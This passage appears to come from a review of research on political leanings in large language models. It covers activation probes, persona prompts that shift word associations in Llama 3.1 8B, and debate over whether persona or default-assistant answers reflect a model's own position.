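A direction may also combine several things. Republican and Democratic politicians differ in religion, region, rhetoric and policy, and a probe could pick up any of these. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single political axis can mix separate concepts in this way. Tianyi Zhang notes in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* that it was unclear how such directions contribute to a model's decisions, and tests their effect on tasks such as detecting political bias.

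Personas seem to change more than a model's position along one direction. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. They measured where its internal representations of 9,493 common words fell on a liberal–conservative axis and a good–bad axis. Without a system prompt, positions on the two axes were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Under the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" also tended to be closer to "good" (0.75). Under the conservative persona, the same was true of words closer to "conservative" (0.79).

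Across eight models, the differences between the liberal and conservative personas correlated with those between simpler word models trained separately on liberal and conservative texts, at 0.64 on average. A persona therefore affects the associations the model draws on, not just the style of the finished text.

Kozlowski and colleagues also trained probes to recognise true statements, using uncontroversial facts and no persona. Most of the probes stayed accurate on such facts when the researchers added a persona. With contested claims that liberals tend to accept, the typical probability of "true" fell well below 50 percent under the conservative persona, though the probe had not changed. The same happened with moral judgements.

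A probe trained on plain facts cannot distinguish "this is true" from "the character I am playing would call this true", because its training data includes no personas, and without a persona the two coincide. This result therefore does not establish that the model "believes" different things under each persona. The persona's effect was also limited. Even when playing a conservative, Llama rarely denied that climate change is real.

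### Whose answers are they?

Researchers disagree about whether a persona's answers are evidence of a model's own leaning. Some see the answers as a performance, in which a model asked to answer as a socialist is following an instruction, like an actor playing a tyrant. This view fits the finding that the model's internal representations of ordinary facts stay in place under a persona while those of contested claims move, as one would expect from a competent portrayal. On this view, a study should report the baseline answers as the model's position and the persona answers as a measure of its skill at portrayal.

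Performance is harder to tell from position in a model than in an actor, because an actor has a life offstage and a model has only its behaviour under different prompts. The training experiments also suggest that a few examples can start a shift in behaviour that more training makes permanent. Whether or not a persona's essay was a performance, it exposes readers to its arguments.

Others argue that the baseline is itself a persona. Developers train chat models to answer as a helpful assistant, and that character has its own associations. When Kozlowski and colleagues told Llama to respond as "a helpful AI assistant", the correlation between "liberal" and "good" rose from 0.02 to 0.21, although nothing in the prompt was political. Llama 2 7B, before post-training gave it a chat character, looked left-wing or right-wing depending on the instruction. If the assistant is one role among many,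 a "no persona" score describes that role, and researchers should test several ordinary system prompts instead of treating an empty one as neutral.

But the assistant differs from other roles because it appears without being requested, most users never see another, and some of its positions persist under other roles. When Gemma 3 27B was told to be a centrist, its answers became milder but mostly stayed on the same side of each issue. This is some evidence that the model has default positions that don't depend only on its assigned role, but it may instead have learned to associate centrism with mildly left-wing answers.

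A more practical approach is to measure only how a model behaves in a given use, without settling whether the views it expresses are its own. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, points out that forcing a model to choose from a list does not reflect how people normally use it, and expects bias to show up more subtly in long answers. Peng and colleagues avoid personas for a similar reason, since personas can introduce framing effects of their own and overlook how models behave in general use. If a chatbot helps people choose whom to vote for, its answers to those people are what matter, and the developer can test those answers.

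Nobody can test every use of a model. A company that fine-tuned a model on right-leaning economics and then tested it only on economics would miss the shift on criminal justice that Graham and colleagues found. To decide which untested uses to check, the company needs some idea of what carries over from one topic or role to another. Comparisons with personas, fine-tuned models and internal activity are useful for this, even to someone who cares only about behaviour.
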